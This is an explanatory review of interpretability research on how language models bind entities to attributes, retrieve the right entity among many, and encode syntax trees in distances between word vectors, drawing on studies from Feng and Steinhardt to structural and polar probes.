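Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) need not be equal. They count as the same ID because the model treats them as a match.

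To answer the question, the model first finds the ID that goes with "Bob", which is 1, and then the attribute with the same ID, which is "Thailand". It then uses what it learned in training to name the capital, Bangkok. The vector at "Thailand" doesn't have to contain a copy of "Bob", which co-location would require.

"Activation" here means a token's vectors across all layers. For entities, Feng and Steinhardt also included the next token, because part of the marker had spread there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later saw similar spreading in the question. When they blocked the last position from attending to both the entity in the question and the token after it, accuracy fell to 8%.

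### Moving and exchanging the parts

If the account is right, an experimenter could replace one item without disturbing the pairing, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose a second text puts Carol in Japan and Dan in Peru. "Japan" and "France" both have ID 0, so copying the activation of "Japan" over that of "France" should make the model answer that Alice is in Tokyo. LLaMA-30b, the model they used for most tests, behaved as predicted. When they replaced both the first entity and its attribute, the model gave the new attribute for the new entity. When asked about the old entity, it gave all the answers about equal probability. They kept the other activations fixed, so the experiment tests how the model uses stored pairs, not how it builds them.

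A model that matched the first person with the first country by their positions in the text would also pass this test, so Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence too. The models they studied apply position information inside each attention layer and do not add it to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people made almost no difference. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, because the model somewhat favoured whichever country seemed to come later. This happened whichever person the question was about, so Feng and Steinhardt treated it as a bias and corrected for it when calculating accuracy.

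The most direct test exchanges the IDs and leaves the content alone. The difference between two IDs is

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0),

which they estimated by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding Δ_A(1) to the activation of "France" and subtracting it from that of "Thailand" should attach France to Bob and Thailand to Alice. The table shows how often the model still answered in line with the original text.

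| IDs exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| The two people's | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

The score compares only the two cities that fit the text, so 0% means the model always ranked the other person's city higher. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original answers, as expected if the model's answer depends only on whether two IDs match.

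The exchange also affected further reasoning. In one test, the prompt also contained facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and a question about a person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b scored 73 to 79% normally, 24 to 28% after one set of IDs was exchanged, and 71 to 77% after both were.

### Which vectors can serve as IDs?

Feng and Steinhardt next gave the two pairs IDs that the model had not produced itself. In LLaMA-13b, they removed the difference between the pairs' IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance (50%), and then added various combinations of measured ID differences. Accuracy stayed near chance when the two new IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. Even combinations with negative coefficients worked. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can distinguish two pairs,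 whereas a computer program can distinguish 1 from 2 as easily as 1 from 200.

Binding IDs from one task often worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a task with three people and three countries by erasing its IDs and replacing them with IDs measured on other tasks. Chance accuracy was 33%.

| Source of the IDs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same task | 88% |
| "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" | 87% |
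| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

The "respectively" sentences show that an ID does not merely mark words in the same sentence or clause. Results were worse on the biographies, probably because each attribute was about a sentence long and the method changes only a single token.

These results come from two older model families, LLaMA and Pythia. Every sufficiently large model in both families used binding IDs, and swapping the IDs worked better in larger models. Later studies found related markers in newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, but reached different conclusions about what a marker represents.

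Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in 2023. They gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned model, two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and at the space after it with those from a prompt in which the labels were swapped. This reversed almost all the answers. The tokens at those positions and their binding IDs were the same in both prompts, so the model must have bound the label to the option by co-location, storing the label itself in the activations at those tokens.

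Binding is also harder when one token is involved in two facts. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on prompts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", in which "food" belongs to two events. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance when asked who did what to which item, and much larger open-weight models often failed, although most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Nobody has established how they do it, but they might store a conjunctive feature such as "Alice prepares", or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens.

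### The marker as an order index

Feng and Steinhardt showed that the IDs of different pairs differ, but not what the differences represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argued that the differences mostly represent the order of the pairs. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations of the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up in the order the text introduced the boxes.

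They then moved the activation for "Z" along this direction in equal steps. In the example above, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the expected fourth object, "coat". Four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. The answers repeated "map" and skipped "coat" because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step may stay within one range or jump over the next. Across the datasets, three steps most often gave the fourth object.

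Dai and colleagues tested whether their direction encodes order in the list or position in the text. They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifted every position but left the order unchanged. The coordinate along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object, whereas a step of a fixed number of tokens would have landed on an "ah".

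This fits with position independence. As it reads, the model identifies a pair as the second one and stores that result in the vectors, so changing a vector's apparent position afterwards does not change its contents.

A shared order index indicates that two items have the same place in the order, but not that one is inside the other. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The indices of the first-mentioned object and the first-mentioned box still matched almost as well as before. The model must therefore get the relation between them from elsewhere.

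A single number also seems too simple when one box holds several objects. In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues tried to predict the places of all the objects in a box from the box's activation. They needed more than 20 directions for a good fit, far more than when each box held one object.

The order direction also appeared in Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Pythia and a Llama model fine-tuned on code. This evidence comes from artificial lists and from activations in the question, so it does not show how the model assigns the indices as it reads the list.

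### A grid for longer texts

Ordinary texts give several facts about each entity, so an entity number alone can't identify an attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) proposed in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. In their stories, three entities each had four attributes. In one, Brad comes from Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit, while Gary comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Houston has the indices (1, 2), for the first entity and second relation, and Berlin has (2, 2). GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 such stories in each of five domains, including cities, jobs and family relationships.

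To find the two indices in Llama3-8B-Instruct, they applied partial least squares to the activations at each attribute in layer 15 of 32. This method finds the directions along which the activations vary most closely with given labels, here the indices, and predicts the labels from the coordinates along those directions. Two to five directions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the attributes along the first two directions, the points formed a grid with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

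The grid is less informative than it looks, because the method is given the indices as labels. As with the Othello probe, a linear map can create structure that the network lacks. Even if the three entities and four relations had seven unrelated directions, with no order among them, a map could send them to evenly spaced coordinates. Dai and colleagues' evidence that the model stores order and not exact numbers is weak for the same reason. They relied on the finding that the activations fitted labels such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 almost as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

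Their patching experiments are better evidence. To prevent the model from finding the answer by matching phrases, they asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm and the answer is the city where Jose lives. They then moved an attribute's activation h towards a chosen point p on the grid:

h′ = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh).

Here W is the fitted map from activations to grid coordinates, and α controls the size of the move. Dai and colleagues tried 10,000 points for each attribute in 50 texts. An attribute scored highest as an answer when its activation was in its own cell of the grid, and its score fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Neighbouring attributes peaked one after another along each axis, which unordered directions would not easily explain. In some domains, though, certain cells were missing from the two-dimensional picture, apparently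 because telling them apart takes more dimensions.

They suggest that the model answers such a question by combining the relation index from "Perm" with the entity index from "Jose" at the last token, then finding the attribute with the same two indices. When they raised either index by one, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next cell rose, whether they changed the example, the person in the question or the last token.

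As a control, they disturbed the activations by increasing amounts, within either the fitted subspace or a random one. Accuracy dropped sharply with the fitted subspace and barely changed with the random one, so the damage was not a general effect of adding noise. But a few random directions out of 4,096 will miss most of what a model uses, so the control doesn't show that the fitted subspace matters more than other informative ones.

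### Does the same grid work in other texts?

Dai and colleagues measured transfer by R², the share of the variation in the indices that a fit explains. In one test, they changed the order of the second and third entities' attributes but kept the order in which the first entity had introduced the relations. A map fitted to the reordered texts had an R² of about 0.8 on the original texts, and vice versa. This suggests that the relation index depends largely on the type of relation, not just on the order in which an entity's attributes appear. Within each of 13 other arrangements, in which entities had different numbers and combinations of relations, R² was about 0.95.

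A map fitted to one domain, such as stories about countries, sometimes worked poorly on another, such as stories about jobs. Fits improved when Dai and colleagues added a translation vector, the average difference between activations with the same indices in the two domains. They conclude that the domains share a grid in shifted positions. However, they define a separate vector for each cell of the grid, so choosing the vector requires already knowing the indices. Adding it also moves each cell's average to that of the same cell in the other domain, even if the two domains have nothing in common. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may contain information about the indices. Using the same vector for every cell would be a fairer test.

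The map also worked where the model's answers were unreliable. In one set of 400 texts, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A map fitted to texts with other entities identified the right person from the activation at "female" 94% of the time when the facts contradicted stereotypes and 95% when they matched them. When asked directly, the model was right about 56% and 100% of the time, respectively. An earlier method that reads whole propositions from activations scored about 83% and 93%. The activations can therefore contain the right binding even when the model gives the wrong answer.

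Evidence from natural text is weaker. On a standard collection of annotated documents, the map predicted the indices better when the passages resembled those used to fit it.

### Reference and content

A feature such as "green" indicates something about the input whatever the other vectors contain, whereas a binding ID is useful only because it matches an ID in another vector, like a cloakroom ticket whose number is also on a coat. Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange shows this most clearly, since changing every ID left the answers intact as long as the matches stayed the same.

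Binding IDs create a problem for anyone who catalogues features by their meaning. They are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since an ID can be a direction like any other and Feng and Steinhardt's formula is an ordinary sum. But someone who looked up the inputs on which the direction for ID 1 is active might find "Bob", "Thailand", "circle" and "blue", and decide that it has no meaning. Automatic labelling could lead to similar mistakes. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that the usual methods rely on the words immediately around a feature's strongest activations. They found that Qwen3-32B represents the traits of the current character and the previous one in largely separate directions at the same token. A feature for "the previous character is tall" would be active in text about somebody else, and a labeller might connect it with the wrong person.

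One reply is that an order index does have a meaning. "Second entity mentioned" is a property of the input that a person can understand and check, and a labeller who thought of order could discover it. The relation axis seems to have even more meaning. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which some relations had similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another. The attributes of those relations had similar coordinates in the fitted subspace.

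The reply shows that the markers can be intelligible, but a list of features would still be incomplete. Suppose it records "square" and "second" at one token and "green" and "second" at another. As with numbered events, a reader has to match the indices to conclude that the square is green, and also has to know that the text relates the two items. The rule for matching lies in the attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule by comparing how queries and keys vary together when a chosen property matches and when it does not. It identifies small subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B in which queries and keys match on binding information. The basic unit for describing the rule is a pair of directions, one for queries and one for keys. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic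 entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines texts in which an entity's state changes, and locates the updated binding in both queries and keys in Gemma models but mainly in keys in Llama models.

Networks seem to develop content-independent markers when a token's content doesn't reliably indicate its role. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. Swapping the average activations for roles A and B switched the model to the other pattern 98% of the time if any token could fill either role in training, but almost never if each token always had the same role, even though both models had learned the task. In a second experiment, with entities and attributes, the diversity of the training data also determined whether binding IDs developed,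 and signs of them appeared even in plain MLPs.

Most of these experiments used texts with two to seven entities. Because models confuse nearby IDs, an order index should become less reliable as the number of entities grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use other mechanisms to retrieve the right entity.

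## How do language models find the right entity among many?

Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" and then the question "Who loves pie?" If it has marked each pair with its place in the order, it can identify "pie" as part of the second pair and then output the name from that pair. This positional account was the prevailing view until 2025, but the best evidence for it came from texts with only two or three pairs. In longer lists, position is one of several signals that models combine.

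### Pointers and addresses

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the positional steps through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model. In their stories, two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The right answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". If the question is about the bottle instead, the right answer is "unknown", because Carla didn't see Bob fill it.

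Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information, such as an order index, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is an address, and the same vector contains a payload, which is content that may be useful later. The copy at the later token is a pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and because the two match, the head copies the payload to the later token. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it can label everything before the question appears and then retrieve only what the question requires.

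Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

1. The vector at "coffee" contains the order indices of "Carla" and "cup" as an address, and its own index, "second drink", as the payload. The question supplies a pointer with the same indices for "Carla" and "cup", so the last token receives "second drink".
2. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer. It matches the index at "coffee", and the last token receives the word itself.

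To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that reversed the order of the people and containers and changed the drinks, so that Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They kept the question the same and patched the last token's vector from this story into the run on the original. If the vector contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Patching at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The last token's vector therefore contains an order index before it contains the answer.

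Another experiment swapped the indices at the people and containers. The swap alone should have no effect, because the address and the pointer both come from those indices and change together. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the addresses stayed the same while the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink.

A third lookback appears when the story adds that one person can see the other's actions. Patching the sentence about visibility alone changed the answer only up to layer 23, and patching the question alone did so only after layer 31. Between those layers, changing the answer required patching both, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. Prakash and colleagues could not determine what this lookback retrieves, though they suspect it is the order index of the person being watched.

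Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. The evidence for lookbacks in BigToM, a set of more varied stories about beliefs, was partial, and the order indices there occupied different directions. A probe for order indices that works on one kind of text may therefore fail on another. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and nearly all the stories had two people. With three people, none of the models could reliably answer questions about who had seen what.

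### One patch, several possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They distinguished three kinds of information that the last token could use to find an answer:

- **Positional retrieval** uses the group's place in the list.
- **Lexical retrieval** uses the entity named in the question.
- **Reflexive retrieval** uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

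All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts that make them conflict. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves, and the answer is "pie", from the second group. The researchers patched the last token's vector from the second prompt into the run on the original, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer.

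| What the patched vector contributes | What it leads to in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second group" | Joe's group | jam |
| "Ann" | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim's group, as before | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patched vector might already contain the word rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt's answer to "cod", which does not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have contained a pointer, which failed because "cod" was not in the original prompt.

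Models need reflexive pointers to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?". Attention runs only backwards, so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, which comes later in the text. As the model reads the text, it copies a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, attention retrieves the pointer from the first "tea" and passes it to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

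Attention-blocking experiments support this explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the item in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. When the answer was the first entity in its group, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90% even when they stopped the item in the question from attending to any of the listed entities. Lexical retrieval needs only the word in the question, so it can work without this attention.

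### A blurred middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the patching test on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten, which ranged from objects in boxes to musicians and their instruments. With 20 groups, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it determined the answer only about 20% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. Many of the other answers were lexical, especially if the answer was the last entity in its group, or reflexive if it was the first. Most of the rest came from groups near the patched position, which suggests that the model still has a positional signal in the middle, but an imprecise one.

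Probes showed the same blurring. They easily identified the first and last groups from the entities' vectors but confused those in the middle, and they did worse as the number of groups grew. The length of the text mattered less, since padding short lists to the length of long ones changed little.

The researchers then built a formula to predict the model's answers after patching. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups p, l and r, the score of group i is

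Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single group. The weights w set the strength of each signal. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to average results from Gemma-2-2B on the music task, with 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They held some combinations back for testing. The table compares the formula with simpler versions. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

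| Version | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three signals, blurred position | 0.95 |
| All three signals, exact position | 0.85 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

Exact position alone does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one. This is strong evidence against the idea that models look up an exact position, but weaker evidence against the positional account in general, because blurred position alone scores 0.76, compared with 0.44 for exact position. The formula also describes a conflict between signals that ordinary text does not create. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer both signals indicated. Imprecise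 signals can therefore support accurate retrieval, as long as their errors don't coincide.

To test longer texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture of signals stayed much the same as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the model relied more on position, although the positional signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts, a problem known as "lost in the middle". But the test covered one small model and one task, and the filler mentioned nothing that the model would need to track.

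### Attention design changes the mixture

The nine models all use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so how well a query matches a key depends partly on the distance between their tokens. Many newer models modify this design, for example by leaving RoPE out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, including nine of these hybrids. Positional retrieval was the most common of the three kinds in every model that used standard RoPE throughout, and in none of the hybrids. Among answers that fitted one of the three kinds, it accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B, a standard model, and 22% in Gemma 4 2B, a hybrid. The two groups are not far apart, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses standard RoPE, 24% of all answers were positional and 23%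 were lexical. In several models, more than a third of all answers fitted none of the three kinds.

These models differ in many ways besides RoPE, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that differed only in their attention. In one, every layer could attend to the whole text. In the other two, half the layers were local and could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens.

| | RoPE, no local layers | RoPE, half the layers local | RoPE in local layers only |
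|---|---|---|---|
| Positional answers after patching | 18% | 19% | 10% |
| Lexical answers after patching | 57% | 47% | 69% |
| Probe accuracy: place in the list | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Probe accuracy: paired object | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Finding all the values stored under one key | 35% | 44% | 81% |
| Finding the value of one key among four | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| Same, when the keys share two of their four words | 85% | 75% | 57% |

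Removing RoPE from the layers that see the whole text seems to weaken the model's record of each item's position, and the model relies more on content. This helps it return every match but makes it worse at choosing between similar keys. The change in retrieval can explain only part of the loss on similar keys, because adding local layers also reduced accuracy without making retrieval less positional. In versions of the models trained further on longer texts, local layers accounted for most of the loss.

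### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how retrieval develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the answer to a query about z is 8. The chain of assignments leading to the answer had one to four steps, and the other lines were distractors.

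Accuracy rose in two jumps. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000 it reached 56%, mostly by outputting the number on the first or second line, where long chains often began. From about step 34,000 its accuracy climbed to more than 99.9%, wherever the answer was. Training runs from five other random starting points went through the same phases.

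To trace how the trained model found the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, then patched vectors one at a time from the changed program into the original program. If a patch made the model output the new number, that vector was carrying the number towards the answer. In the example, the number would travel from "8" to the right-hand side of q = b, then to the right-hand side of z = q, and finally to the query. One attention head contributed to both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse some components.

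The vector on the right-hand side of an assignment contained both the variable's name and its number. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encoded the number and 26 that encoded the name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. In a lookback, the name would be the address and the number would be the payload. Because the address is a name, this mechanism resembles lexical retrieval more than positional retrieval.

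The trained model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. It also did well on combinations of variables and numbers missing from its training data. But it still used its early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and its accuracy on those programs dropped sharply if they were much shorter or longer than the ones in training. The explanation of its general method is also incomplete. In four-step programs, patching could not trace the number after the second assignment, and a method that takes about one layer per step could not follow 13 steps in 12 layers.

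Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read every variable's value after each line. The best probe identified 31% of the assigned values and recovered the complete state only 9% of the time. The model seems to route the values it needs without keeping a full, easily readable record of the program.

### When the facts change

Language models may not keep a running record of where each object is. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. They trained linear probes on activations at the last token before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for the contents of the box being asked about were almost 90% accurate, where chance was 50%. Probes for the location of every object mentioned stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%.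 A linear probe could miss a record stored in another form, but the results suggest that the model gathers the relevant facts only after the text specifies which box the question is about.

The model also does not seem to apply the changes one after another. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read from earlier layers, and they were not. The model processes "put" much like the initial description, passing order indices through the same subspace for both. For "remove", it attaches a tag to the object that suppresses it as an answer for every box, not just the one it left. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict mistakes that earlier tests had missed, confirmed that the model made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. Correctly predicting new errors is good evidence for this description of the model's internal process.

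*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models look up bindings again when they need them. In its texts, two things each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one thing, probes decoded that thing's colours only slightly better than the other's (by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model), and the difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

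### From templates to stories

Nearly all this evidence comes from text generated from templates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of signals when they varied the wording of each group, but ordinary prose also refers to people by pronouns and scatters facts about them over many sentences. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short, readable stories about people moving objects, which are somewhat closer to ordinary prose but also came from templates. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered questions about the stories almost perfectly. People who had 40 seconds to read each story were right 75% of the time on open questions and 79% on multiple choice, and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well as they did.

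Drożdż and Heilbron measured only the models' answers, which don't show how the models found them. The stories also involved at most four objects. Positional retrieval alone might be enough for so few, so the results don't show how accurately models answer when positional retrieval becomes unreliable.

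## Can the grammar of a sentence be read from distances between word vectors?

Grammar largely determines which words in a sentence belong together. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. A reader has to connect "was" with "chef", six places earlier, rather than with "store", the word just before it. Linguists draw such connections as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root depends on another word, called its head. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that uses this sentence, counts one step in the tree from "was" to "chef" and four from "was" to "store".

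In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed that language models store a sentence's syntax tree as distances between word vectors. Words close together in the tree would have vectors close together, once a linear map has removed everything unrelated to grammar. The tree would be spread over the vectors of all the words, whereas using a matrix for each branch can pack a tree into a single vector.

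### The structural probe

The probe predicts the number of steps between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Here hᵢ is the activation vector of word i at a chosen layer, B is a learned matrix, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only B, which is the same for every sentence. It minimises the sum, over all training sentences, of

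(1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)|,

where n is the number of words and T(i, j) is the number of steps between the words in a tree drawn by human annotators. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning chose the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

Distances don't indicate which of two linked words is the head. A second probe learns a separate matrix B so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates the word's depth, its number of steps from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

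Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with attention to the words on both sides, and ELMo is an older recurrent model.

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correlation with true distances | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baselines* | | | |
| Each word linked to the next | 49% | 0.58 | 3% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 27% | 0.44 | 54% |
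| The same, averaged with nearby words | 52% | 0.61 | 54% |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 60% | 0.73 | 64% |
| *Trained models* | | | |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77% | 0.83 | 87% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 80% | 0.85 | 88% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 82% | 0.87 | 90% |

BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but accuracy stopped improving when B mapped them to more than 64 or 128 dimensions. The tree therefore seems to take up only a small part of the space.

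### Why squared distance?

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offered a mathematical reason. Give each link in the tree its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at zero, and put every other word one unit from its head in the direction of their link. In "Dogs bite old men", "dogs" and "men" depend on "bite", and "old" depends on "men". The positions are

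- bite: (0, 0, 0)
- dogs: (1, 0, 0)
- men: (0, 1, 0)
- old: (0, 1, 1).

The difference between "dogs" and "old" is (1, −1, −1), whose squared length is 3. The path in the tree also has three links, from "dogs" to "bite" to "men" to "old". By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, so the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links on the path between them.

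Plain distances between word vectors can't exactly match the distances in most parse trees. In "Dogs often bite men", the other three words depend on "bite". If plain distances matched the tree, "dogs" and "often" would each be 1 unit from "bite" and 2 units from each other, so "bite" would be halfway between them. For the same reason, "bite" would be halfway between "dogs" and "men". "Often" and "men" would then be at the same point, although they are two steps apart in the tree. Coenen and colleagues proved that if distance is raised to any power below 2, some tree has no exact representation.

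The exact construction needs a new perpendicular direction for each link. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which also makes superposition possible. A network could therefore place each word one unit from its head in a random direction and get roughly the right distances, without taking the rest of the tree into account.

BERT-large only approximates this ideal. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of each type of link in the space found by the probe. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, when all of them should be 1. Distances may therefore also contain some information about the type of link.

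### Who bites whom

Even a perfect set of distances would not distinguish "Dogs bite men" from "Men bite dogs". In both, each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun. Depth doesn't help, because both nouns are one step below the verb. The probe recovers which words are linked but not their roles. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) calculated in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that five words can form 125 different trees if the links have no direction or label, and just over a billion if they have both.

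The missing information could be in the direction from one word to another. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, examined the difference vector

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

for each link in a large set of sentences. They had trained B only on distances, so it had no information about types of relation. When they plotted the difference vectors in two dimensions, the vectors formed clusters that largely matched linguists' categories. Subjects were separate from objects, and English and French examples of the same relation fell into the same cluster.

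Some clusters reflected word order more than grammar. Adjectives before a noun were separate from those after it, and phrases such as "in the morning" tended to cluster with subjects when the phrase came near the start of a sentence and with objects when it came elsewhere. The evidence is also visual, since Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters matched the categories. The clusters appeared with t-SNE, a plotting method that can distort distances, but not with principal component analysis.

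In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to use direction as well as distance. Their polar probe learns one matrix, trained so that squared distances match the tree, as before, and difference vectors are parallel for links of the same type and perpendicular for links of different types. To label a new link, the probe finds the type whose average vector is closest to the link's difference vector. If the vector is reversed, the other word is the head. The vector between "bite" and "dogs" should match the subject direction in "Dogs bite men" and the object direction in "Men bite dogs".

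Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type had more similar directions than two links of different types. The figure was 95% for the polar probe, 74% for the structural probe, and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on an untrained model. The model's raw vectors, with no probe, scored 80%. They suggest that the raw vectors scored above chance because nouns, verbs and other word classes already occupy different regions. A vector from a noun to an adjective, for example, would then reveal the type of link even if the model had no code for relations. Word class can't explain how the probe separates subjects from objects, since both are usually nouns attached to verbs.

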